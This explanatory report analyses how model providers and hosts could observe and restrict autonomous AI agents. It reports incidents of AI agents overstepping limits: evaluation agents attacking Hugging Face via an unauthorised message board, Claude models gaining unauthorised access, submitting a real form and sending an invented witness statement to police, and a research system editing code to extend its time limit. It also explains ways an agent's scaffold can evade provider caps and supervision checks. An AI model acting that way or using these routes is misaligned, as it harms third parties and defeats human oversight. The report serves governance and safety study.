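# Limiting autonomous AI agents through model API providers or through hosting providers

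## How an agent is split between a program, a machine and a model

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the answers. A person gives it a task, such as fixing a bug in a company's software, and the agent works through it in many small steps, opening files, running commands, reading web pages and sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after each answer, an agent keeps going until the model's output contains no further action to take or something stops it.

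Every agent needs a program, a machine and a model. The program, called the *scaffold* (some companies call it a harness), calls the model, carries out the actions and keeps the record. It can run on a laptop or on a machine rented from a *host*, meaning any company that rents out machines, from Amazon's cloud to small server firms. The model usually runs on a different machine. The strongest models run on the servers of a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over the internet. A company that sells its own model this way is a *model provider*. Other developers publish the trained parameters of their models, and anyone with enough hardware can run these *open-weight models* without anyone's permission.

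Some researchers want *autonomy restrictions*, rules that limit how long, or with which powers, an agent may act without a person deciding. Two candidates for enforcing these rules are the company that serves the model and the company that rents out the machine. Each company runs a very different part of the agent.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of the company's developer documentation, reduces the matter to a loop:

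1. The scaffold sends the provider a request. It contains the instructions, the task and a list of tools, meaning actions the model may ask for, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes.
2. The provider runs the model on this text (engineers call this *inference*) and returns the output. If the model needs something done, the output contains a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run this shell command".
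3. The scaffold carries out the call and captures the result.
4. The scaffold sends a new request, which holds the original messages, the tool call and the result.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for as long as the responses contain tool calls.

The machine sends out a lot of information in step 1. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a useful example because its code is public and one of its engineers has described its traffic in detail. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the opening request includes the folders the model may write to, when it should ask the user for permission, its working directory and the machine's shell. The provider therefore receives the agent's permission settings along with the task, at least when the scaffold sends them accurately.

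Step 3 happens out of the provider's reach. The model only writes a request, and code on the customer's side decides whether to execute it, refuse it or ask a person first. Anthropic notes that its model never receives the implementation of a customer's tool, only the customer's description of it and the result that comes back. Nothing in the protocol ensures that the description matches what the tool does. A tool named "save_note" could save a note, or it could post the text to a public website.

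By the end of each turn (one pass round the loop), the scaffold has the full record and the provider has received a copy. The host has the machine, including its disk, memory and network connection, but the requests cross the network in encrypted form. The customer cannot read everything either. Bolin explains that OpenAI returns the model's reasoning from earlier steps in encrypted form. Codex has to keep this reasoning and send it back, but only OpenAI's servers can decrypt it.

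### Two hundred turns

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or a piece of one), adds 1,000 tokens per turn, and runs for 200 turns without shortening its history. The first request carries 5,000 tokens, the next 6,000, and the last 204,000. For N turns with a starting context C and an addition of a tokens per turn, the total input is

N × C + a × N(N − 1)/2

which here gives 1,000,000 + 19,900,000, or 20.9 million tokens. Only 204,000 of these are new. The other 99% is repetition, and because the second term grows with the square of N, a run of 400 turns would need 81.8 million tokens, nearly four times as many.

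The repetition comes from how the APIs work. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, meaning that it stores nothing between requests, so the customer always sends the whole conversation. Codex does the same with OpenAI's API, and Bolin concedes that the volume of data it sends grows quadratically over a conversation. With prompt caching, a server that has already processed the opening of a prompt can reuse that computation. The model still has to take in the same number of tokens, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out in its account of what coding agents consume.

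Real agents behave much like this, but less regularly. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software bugs, four times each, and logged every request. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and input rather than output drove the cost, even with caching. The most expensive bug took around 7 million more tokens, on average, than the cheapest. A run of 20.9 million tokens is long by comparison, though the bugs were fairly contained tasks and all eight models date from 2025. The most expensive of the four runs on a bug typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. In the more expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

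Two features of current systems would reduce the total number of tokens sent. One is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces a long history with a short summary. Codex now does this automatically once the conversation passes a set length. If the agent in the example compacted once, after turn 100, and went back to 5,000 tokens, it would send 10.9 million tokens rather than 20.9 million, excluding the request that produces the summary. The other feature is storage by the provider. Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, keep the conversation on its servers so that each later request carries only the new messages. OpenAI has an optional equivalent, but as of January 2026 Codex did not use it, partly so that it could serve customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to retain their data. OpenAI receives these customers' transcripts repeatedly but does not store them, which is a problem for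 any rule that depends on the provider reviewing finished runs.

In the same run, the rented machine executed perhaps 200 short commands and spent most of its time waiting for replies. It uploaded about 80 megabytes, assuming roughly four characters per token. A small machine can handle several such agents at once. *Claude API Tool Use* (2026), one developer's account of his own setup, describes running ten of them as shell scripts on a rented virtual server. An agent that compiles large programs or trains models would load its machine far more. Over a *session* (all the model requests in one run of one agent), the provider receives the transcript 200 times in readable form, while the host carries 200 encrypted exchanges, possibly over a handful of connections, since software often reuses them.

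### Where the roles merge

In the example, a customer's scaffold runs on a rented machine and calls a model through an API. This is one of several arrangements in use.

| Arrangement | Who runs the loop | Who runs the model | Where the actions execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold on a rented server | Customer | Model provider | Host's machine |
| Scaffold on a laptop | User | Model provider | User's machine |
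| Agent run by the model provider | Model provider | Model provider | Provider's machines |
| The same, with the customer's own sandbox | Model provider | Model provider | Customer's machine, or another company's |
| Server and model access from one cloud | Customer | Cloud or model provider, depending on the contract | Cloud's machine |
| Open-weight model at home | User | User | User's machine |

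Codex in its basic form is a local program that runs on the user's own computer. No hosting provider is involved, so a rule for hosting providers would not cover it.

Model providers have also begun to run the loop themselves. In the service described in Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which is still in beta, the customer picks a model, instructions and tools and then starts a session. Anthropic supplies the scaffold and, by default, an isolated machine (a sandbox) in which the commands run. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company first put everything into one container, then split it into a log of events, a loop that calls the model, and a sandbox, so that each could run in a different place. The log stays on Anthropic's servers until the customer deletes it, and a whole run can be reconstructed from it, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic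 surfaces*. The provider therefore knows which calls its own loop passed on for execution, whereas it has to trust the customer about this when the customer runs the loop.

OpenAI has built something similar into its ordinary API. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how the API forwards the model's shell commands to a container that OpenAI hosts, feeds the output back to the model and repeats until the model proposes no more commands. All outbound traffic from the container passes through a proxy that allows only listed destinations. For such an agent, OpenAI is both model provider and host, so it can read the transcript and block connections. If the customer adds their own tools, however, the API hands control back to the customer's program for calls to those tools.

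The model provider can also run the loop itself. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced self-hosted sandboxes as a public beta. With these, the loop stays on Anthropic's infrastructure while the commands run on the customer's machines or those of a specialised sandbox company. In this setup, Anthropic can end the run by stopping the loop, but it does not control the network on which the agent acts.

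Anthropic also offers its managed agents through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so a customer can rent a server and buy access to the model from the same cloud company. This kind of resale makes it harder to count the companies that a rule would have to bind.

A user can also run an open-weight model at home. Bolin notes that users can configure where Codex sends its requests, so it works with any server that implements the same interface. A user can therefore keep the scaffold and tools they are used to and change one setting to replace OpenAI's model with one on their own computer. No company then receives the transcript or rents out the machine.

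### Why a rule needs an enforcer

Writing an agent loop is easy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a multi-step agent with two lines of simplified code, a "while" statement that checks whether to continue and an instruction to execute the next step. Working scaffolds are longer, but several good ones are free to download. A ban on autonomous agents that applied only to people who write loops would cover anyone able to write a short script, and nobody could check whether they complied.

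Models are much harder to produce. Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for the 2025 AI Agent Index and found that most run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families; only the frontier laboratories and Chinese developers used their own models. They also found that no company is clearly responsible for the agent, because one makes the model, another builds the scaffold and a third deploys the result. The index uses public information up to the end of 2025 and covers well-known commercial products, so it provides little evidence about homemade agents.

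Mitchell and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face, a company best known for distributing open-weight models, argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They consider values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and argue that most of the risks grow as the user gives up control, while semi-autonomous systems keep much of the benefit. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and only human cross-checking exposed the error. They rely more on reasoning and precedent than on measurement. Their definition is also hard to apply, because any agent with a shell routinely writes and executes code, so whether it fits the definition depends largely on what counts as a predefined constraint. They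 call for override systems and for ways to verify that agents stay within their limits, but they do not name anyone who would make developers comply.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and drives the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. At level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. Staufer and colleagues used this scale in their index and put browser agents at levels 4 and 5.

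Feng, McDonald and Zhang are less categorical than Mitchell and colleagues about the top level. They think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow for exceptions, such as a closed simulation or a task so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so the same model with the same tools can work at any of the five levels. They suggest that an outside body, perhaps a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, should test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate.

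If they are right, an agent's autonomy level is mostly a property of the scaffold, which is a problem for limiting agents through either model providers or hosts. An agent at level 4 moves to level 5 when its owner deletes the lines that pause for approval, and this change would void its certificate without stopping the agent. The model provider did not write those lines, and the host has no ordinary reason to read them. An approval in the transcript also doesn't prove that a person gave it, since the "user" in this framework can be another AI agent.

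## What a model provider can see of an agent

A model provider can observe a customer's agent through the text that crosses its API and the account that pays for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that the provider is well placed to monitor agents because it generally has access to all of the model's outputs, including every action the model proposes. The operator of an outside service, such as a flight-booking site, knows only what happens on its own site. The provider can also access the inputs in principle, though it may choose not to collect them to respect its users' privacy. When the customer runs the scaffold, the software that calls the model and carries out its actions, the provider sees only what the scaffold forwards.

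### What the requests contain and what they leave out

| What reaches the provider | What the provider can learn from it | What the provider cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the customer's standing instructions) | The agent's purpose and its stated limits | Whether the scaffold enforces those limits |
| Tool list | The powers the agent claims to have, such as a shell, email or payments | What each tool does when it runs |
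| Tool calls | Every action the model proposed | Whether the scaffold carried it out |
| Returned results | What the scaffold reports back | Whether the report is true |
| Account | Who pays | Who uses the agent, and whether they hold other accounts |
| Timing | When requests arrive and how fast they follow each other | What happened during a pause |
| Token counts | How much text the model reads and writes | How much of the work went to other models |

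When an agent trades cryptocurrency, the model provider receives a tool call that orders a purchase, then a result that confirms it. The confirmation could come from an exchange or from a test program that generates fake ones. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot determine whether the trades its model orders take place. It also believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its traffic were security evaluations. A provider that cut off every agent that seemed to be stealing data would therefore cut off many professional security testers.

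A model provider can see whether a tool call ran more easily than whether the user approved it. A refusal usually appears in the transcript, because the scaffold has to return a reason for the missing result. But if the user approves, the provider receives a tool call followed by its result, just as it would from a scaffold that never asks for approval.

The time between requests gives a model provider limited evidence of whether a person is checking each of an agent's actions. If the next request arrives 300 milliseconds after the model asked to run a command, nobody had time to read the command, so the provider can conclude that no person approved that particular action, although someone may have approved all such actions in advance. The provider can infer very little from a gap of 40 minutes, because a person may have reviewed the command or been away, or the command may have taken that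 long to run. A customer who wanted to look supervised could also program a delay.

The provider also doesn't know what other models the agent uses. A scaffold can send planning to one company's model and routine steps to another's. If it switches companies partway through a run, the first company sees the conversation stop, which looks much like a finished task. An agent can also create sub-agents, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had a method for determining when one had done so.

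The account identifies whoever pays, which may be a company with thousands of users behind a single key. One person can also hold several accounts. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that customer identity checks in AI normally concern large, identifiable customers who commit to long training jobs. API traffic consists of huge numbers of small requests, many generated by programs, and nobody has worked out how such checks would operate there. Ansari also rates the feasibility of twenty ways to govern models in use, and finds that fifteen already have some technical basis in commercial products. That readiness holds only if the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. The ratings are one author's judgement, and a second rater checked only seven of them.

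### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

A study Anthropic published in February 2026 shows what a provider could learn about its customers' agents. The researchers defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. They could apply this definition without knowing anything about a customer's scaffold, since tool calls pass through the API. They had Claude, Anthropic's own model, classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, using the system prompt and the conversation up to each call. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data themselves, so they checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

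According to these classifications, 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample still contained about 270,000 calls with no sign of a person and about 8,000 actions that appeared irreversible. Anthropic's headline figures don't show how much these two groups overlap, which is what anyone restricting agents' autonomy would most need to know.

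On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. It could not test the second explanation on the API because it cannot directly measure how long API users have been working with agents.

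The researchers describe their human-involvement estimates as an upper bound because the classifier, Claude, tended to overcount. Checks by hand showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but that it sometimes found one where there was none. Many transcripts contain text from a person who is not steering the agent, such as a social media post that the agent has to moderate. A footnote calls the 80% figure an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight, although that figure covers safeguards of every kind. The 73% figure is presumably too high because of the same classification errors.

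The 73% figure isn't a strict bound, though. Anthropic also warns that an agent that looks autonomous through the API may have a person reviewing its work downstream, where the provider can't see. If many customers work this way, the true share of supervised work could be higher. Nobody outside the customers' companies can say whether this effect is larger than that of the misclassified transcripts, which push the estimate up.

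Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions. Cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. The riskiest cluster in the published examples, at 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, was building hidden ways to extract access keys under the guise of ordinary development work. Anthropic expects that many clusters of this sort were evaluations. The scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one.

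Two features of the method limit its use to a rule-maker. The sample consists of tool calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that makes 200 calls counts forty times as much as an agent that books a restaurant in five. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, the finding behind The Decoder's headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and some of that share will come from counting calls. The system also dropped any cluster with too few customers or distinct calls, which protects privacy but would also hide a dangerous use by a handful of customers.

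### Why requests do not add up to sessions

A limit on how long an agent may run without a person needs a starting point, which the public API doesn't supply. Anthropic writes that it has "no reliable way" to link independent API requests into sessions because it has a limited view of how customers build their agents. Only the customer's scaffold can match a request to its run.

A provider could probably link the requests of a simple agent with a single growing conversation by comparing their openings, since each request repeats the text of the one before. Providers already do something similar to save money. Anthropic says that when a customer uses prompt caching, it temporarily stores hashed versions of prompts (short fingerprints from which nobody can read the text) to recognise a prompt it has seen before.

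Linking requests by their matching openings would work much less well on the agents that restrictions are mainly meant for. Compaction rewrites the conversation and a sub-agent starts a new one, so each breaks the chain of matching requests. A company that serves thousands of users also sends thousands of requests with identical openings that belong to separate runs. An operator who wanted to stay under a time limit could easily cause any of these problems on purpose. Requiring customers to attach a session number to each request would be simpler, but an uncooperative customer would just issue a new number.

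By contrast, Anthropic writes the scaffold for Claude Code, its own coding agent, so it can link requests into sessions and follow a task from start to finish. It measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the time grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. The data predate the more capable models that Anthropic released from June 2026 onwards, so they are weak evidence of how long the longest runs are today.

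Anthropic could also see how users handled approvals. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway.

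On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Getting approval or confirmation before acting accounted for 11% of its stops. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

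None of these numbers is available when the same model runs in someone else's scaffold. Anthropic could tell a regulator how many Claude Code sessions ran for an hour without a person, but for the rest of its API business it could report only the share of individual tool calls that appeared supervised. The managed agents described in the previous section are closer to Claude Code in this respect, because the provider runs the loop and the customer explicitly opens each session.

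### How long providers keep the text

A provider can check each request as it arrives without storing the text, but it needs stored text to look back over a run, compare accounts or investigate a complaint. The three largest American providers all keep the text for weeks by default, though they offer exceptions. The table gives their terms as of autumn 2026.

| Service | Default | Main exceptions |
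|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs for up to 30 days | Approved customers can exclude their content |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | Approved projects can have content removed before logging |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Only prompts under suspicion, for up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment | No human review for customers with a master agreement |
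| Google Cloud, advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses for up to 30 days | Some model providers grant exemptions |
| Anthropic API | Deletion within 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years; approved customers can have no storage |
| Anthropic's most capable models | At least 30 days | Temporary exemption for eligible businesses |

OpenAI generates these logs for all use of its API and may keep them for longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm. Under zero data retention, the logs leave out the customer's prompts and the model's answers. Customers need OpenAI's approval for this option, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models and customers to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI's agents endpoint stores the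 state of the work until the customer deletes it and is not eligible for zero retention, so customers with the strictest privacy demands have a reason to run the loop themselves, which lets OpenAI see less.

Google's retention periods are longer, but they don't cover all prompts or customers. The Gemini API keeps prompts, the accompanying context and outputs for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google's cloud business has separate terms, under which the 90 days apply only to prompts that automated systems find suspicious. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement, who tend to be larger, are exempt from that logging unless they agree otherwise. Under zero retention on the Gemini API, Google removes the text and also clears IP addresses and account identifiers before it writes the log, according to its *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*. The remaining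 record therefore cannot be used to search for one customer's pattern of use. Zero retention does not cover an agent's use of Google's search feature, because Google stores those prompts and outputs for 30 days and customers cannot turn this storage off.

Anthropic's ordinary terms resemble OpenAI's, except that Anthropic keeps flagged material for much longer. When its classifiers flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* It retains classifier results even for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

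From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires all prompts and outputs for its strongest models, called Mythos and Fable, to be stored for 30 days. The rule also applies to customers who had zero retention and to those who reach the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations, and a small set of approved reviewers can do so only for reasons such as a flag from the automated systems. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six Mythos and Fable models and described a temporary exemption that lets eligible companies use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can modify or withdraw the exemption.

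### What zero retention does to detection

Without storage, a provider can still run a classifier on each request while it is in memory and refuse to answer, but it can no longer compare requests. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers assess each interaction individually, while some serious risks become visible only across several. Its examples include people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, people who coordinate across accounts, and an agent that continues to act after someone has told it to stop. In The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, an OpenAI representative gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together look like an attempted cyberattack.

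Anthropic draws the same conclusion more bluntly in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It writes that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is "not sufficient", because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. It adds that criminals steal business customers' credentials, which is difficult to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour over time. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play this down, which makes the claim more credible. Many of its customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with compulsory data storage.

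The loss is smaller for a single agent than these statements suggest. In the 200-turn example from the previous section, a classifier that reads only the last request reads the entire transcript. Even with zero retention, the provider can see a long run by one agent, provided the scaffold hasn't compacted the history. However, it can't see that the same customer ran fifty such agents, that a sub-agent did the worst part, or that an earlier run ended in a refusal.

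Limits on the number of requests, tokens used per hour or simultaneous connections need only usage figures. OpenAI classes usage statistics and billing information as system data, separate from customer content. A provider could therefore enforce these limits under zero retention, but not rules about an agent's behaviour over several runs.

In August and September 2026, both companies announced ways to store content while keeping it private. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, leaves the content on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under a key the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a signal with the type and severity of the problem. OpenAI's staff do not see the text even when the system flags it, but the company can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. Axios' *OpenAI previews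 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. By November, OpenAI had added the system to its retention terms.

Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags straight to the customer, whose own staff review them. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer described this as the bank keeping custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. The arrangement is sensible for a bank worried about stolen credentials or a runaway agent, but a dishonest customer would receive the warnings about its own conduct. Anthropic presumably relies on its choice of customers to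 limit this risk, and it developed the scheme with large regulated companies.

An autonomy restriction would have the same problem. If the rule required a person to supervise the agent, but the only record of supervision was in the customer's own storage and only the customer received the flags, the provider would have to trust the customer's claim that it was complying. OpenAI's design gives the provider slightly more information, a category and a severity score, which is enough to suspend an account.

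### Who noticed first

The clearest case of a provider catching misuse by an agent in its own traffic is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported disrupting in November 2025. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group that it labels GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, then spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. The attackers used Claude Code, where Anthropic can connect requests into sessions. That may have helped, though one case is not enough to tell whether it did. By the time Anthropic acted, the group had already broken into a small number of its roughly thirty targets. The public account of the detection is the company's own.

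Agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI had far more information about these agents than it would have about a customer's, since it ran both the model and the evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's own model had written the messages, but the company learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

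OpenAI took longer to learn of another intrusion, a June 2026 attack on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of that attack in August.

Anthropic's record on its own evaluations is similar. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It had started reviewing records of its models' runs that month, beginning with cybersecurity tests, and later added search tests on live websites, internal use and training environments with internet access. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese trade report, describes the findings of the wider review, which Anthropic published on 9 October. One model had run commands on a university's server. An unreleased research model, unable to open the test's copy of a government form, had found the real form and submitted it.

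Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder to a police tip line. The police system treated it as spam, so it never reached the investigators. Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. In a separate case, the model had instructions to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic judged the real-world effects of the incidents to be minor, but cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring work.

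These misses show that a provider can hold a complete transcript without anyone reading it in time. In the October cases, the evidence went unnoticed in Anthropic's records until someone went through them. The misses don't measure how often a provider overlooks a customer's agent, because they happened inside the laboratories, where the systems that watch customers for misuse may not have been running. Nobody has published that rate, and a provider could hardly calculate it, because overlooked agents go unreported.

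Delay matters more when the agent belongs to a customer, because the provider deletes the evidence. The Medicare intrusion took place in June and OpenAI heard of it in August, at least 32 days later. If a customer's agent had been responsible and no classifier had flagged it at the time, a provider that keeps logs for 30 days would already have deleted the evidence.

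## What a model provider can do to limit an agent

An agent cannot choose its next action until the model answers, so a provider can halt any agent that depends on its model by refusing the next request. This works even if the provider noticed the agent late, and it requires no access to the customer's machine. But it doesn't stop work that the scaffold has already started, such as a running script, or undo completed actions, such as sending an email.

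The bluntest option is to refuse every request. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, urged AI companies to prepare five kinds of restriction in advance: blocking particular users, limiting how often customers can call the model, removing capabilities or features, prohibiting particular uses, and shutting the model down. They excluded models that anyone can download, where they considered such restrictions largely unenforceable.

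The table lists seven restrictions that a provider could apply to agents. Providers already use most of them in some form, though usually for other reasons.

| Restriction | What triggers it | What the scaffold gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use for verified accounts only | A request with a tool list from an unverified account | An error, before the model runs |
| Cap on consecutive tool calls | Too many tool calls since the last human message | An error, or a reply asking a person to confirm |
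| Rate limit | More requests or tokens per minute than the account's allowance | An error, often with a time to wait |
| Strong capabilities for vetted customers only | A request for a restricted model or a restricted kind of help | An error or a refusal |
| Model trained to stop and ask | The model's own uncertainty about the next step | A question in ordinary text, with no tool call |
| Account suspension | Signs of misuse or of a stolen key | An error on every request from that account |
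| Model withdrawal | A danger or fault in the model itself | An error for every customer of that model |

### Tools for verified accounts only

The tool list is a separate part of the request, so a provider could easily reject requests that contain one if the customer has not proved their identity. Verifying identity is harder. According to Ansari, the large providers authenticate accounts and can trace requests to them, but this falls short of the identity checks that regulators require of banks. Anthropic collects identity documents only in certain circumstances. Providers currently sort customers largely by payment history. As of May 2026, OpenAI had six usage tiers, and customers moved up them by paying amounts from $5 to $1,000, so a customer with bad intentions could move up as easily as anyone else.

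Verification would also identify only the account holder. One of the thousands of users behind a company's account, or somebody who stole its key, could still run the agent. A scaffold can also work without the official tool list by describing the available commands in its instructions and picking them out of the model's ordinary text, as many early agent programs did. To catch this, the provider would have to read and judge the text, which is slower and less reliable than checking whether a request contains a list.

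Requiring identity verification for tool use would also affect a lot of harmless software, such as customer-service chatbots that look up orders. Students, hobbyists and people without acceptable identity papers would lose access to agents. A milder rule could let unverified accounts use tools that only read information, but the provider knows what a tool does only from the customer's description.

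### A cap on the 200-turn agent

Suppose that a provider stops any agent after 50 consecutive tool calls without a message from a person. The example agent from the first section takes 200 turns, which means 199 tool calls and a final answer. For T tool calls and a cap of K, the number of human messages that the run needs is

⌈T/K⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. In this case the answer is 3. If each turn takes 20 seconds, the run lasts 67 minutes and somebody has to come back about every 17 minutes. A cap of 10 would require 19 messages, roughly one every three minutes. An agent that its owner left running overnight would stop after its fiftieth call and wait until morning.

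A customer who doesn't want to come back can have the scaffold send "continue" instead. The scaffold writes the messages in each request and labels them with a role, so the provider cannot tell a typed message from a generated one. Three extra messages add almost nothing to the 20.9 million tokens that the run sends. A provider could look for suspiciously uniform messages, but another model can write varied ones. Anthropic's classifier sometimes wrongly identified a human participant even when it had the whole conversation.

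Some agents would escape the cap without anyone trying to evade it. Each sub-agent starts a new conversation with its count at zero, so four sub-agents making about 50 calls each would never trigger the cap. Compaction has a similar effect. If the scaffold compacts the history whenever it reaches 100 turns, a provider that counts calls in the transcript will never see more than about 100 in a row, so a cap of 150 would have no effect, however long the run.

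The cap also counts calls, however much each one does. An agent can use one call to run a single command or a script of 500 commands that it wrote. Developers whose agents kept hitting the cap would have a reason to pack more into each call, which would give a person fewer chances to step in.

Ansari describes how Anthropic and Google attach cryptographic signatures to their models' reasoning, so that when a scaffold sends the reasoning back, the company can check that its own model wrote it. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google rejects a request if a required signature is missing. Messages from people carry no such signature. A provider could create an equivalent by sending the account holder to its own website or app to confirm that the run should go on, but this would show only that a person or program with access to the account clicked a button. Among customers who run their own scaffolds, the cap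 would therefore mainly limit those who want to comply.

A provider's limit of 50 calls without a human message could still be useful, because an agent may go wrong even when its owner is honest. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of a system for automating research. When its experiments ran past the team's time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An agent on a customer's machine cannot edit a counter on the provider's servers, so a runaway loop would stop after 50 calls unless the agent could alter its own scaffold and write the "human" messages itself.

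### The dispute over approving every action

The strictest version of the cap sets K at 1, so that a person has to approve every action. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic warns policymakers that such requirements "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its main evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic concludes that oversight depends on whether people can intervene when it matters, and that it's too early for rules on how they should do so.

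The evidence supports this conclusion only in part. The study shows what experienced users do, but it doesn't compare how often things go wrong when people approve each step with how often they go wrong when people watch and interrupt. The interruptions also had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nearly all of the evidence comes from software work, where, as Anthropic points out, people can test and review the output before they release it. Someone overseeing an agent in medicine or law may need as much expertise to check the result as to produce it.

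Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells Claude Code and charges API customers by the token, and an agent that waits for a person at every step is slower and less attractive, and uses fewer tokens per day.

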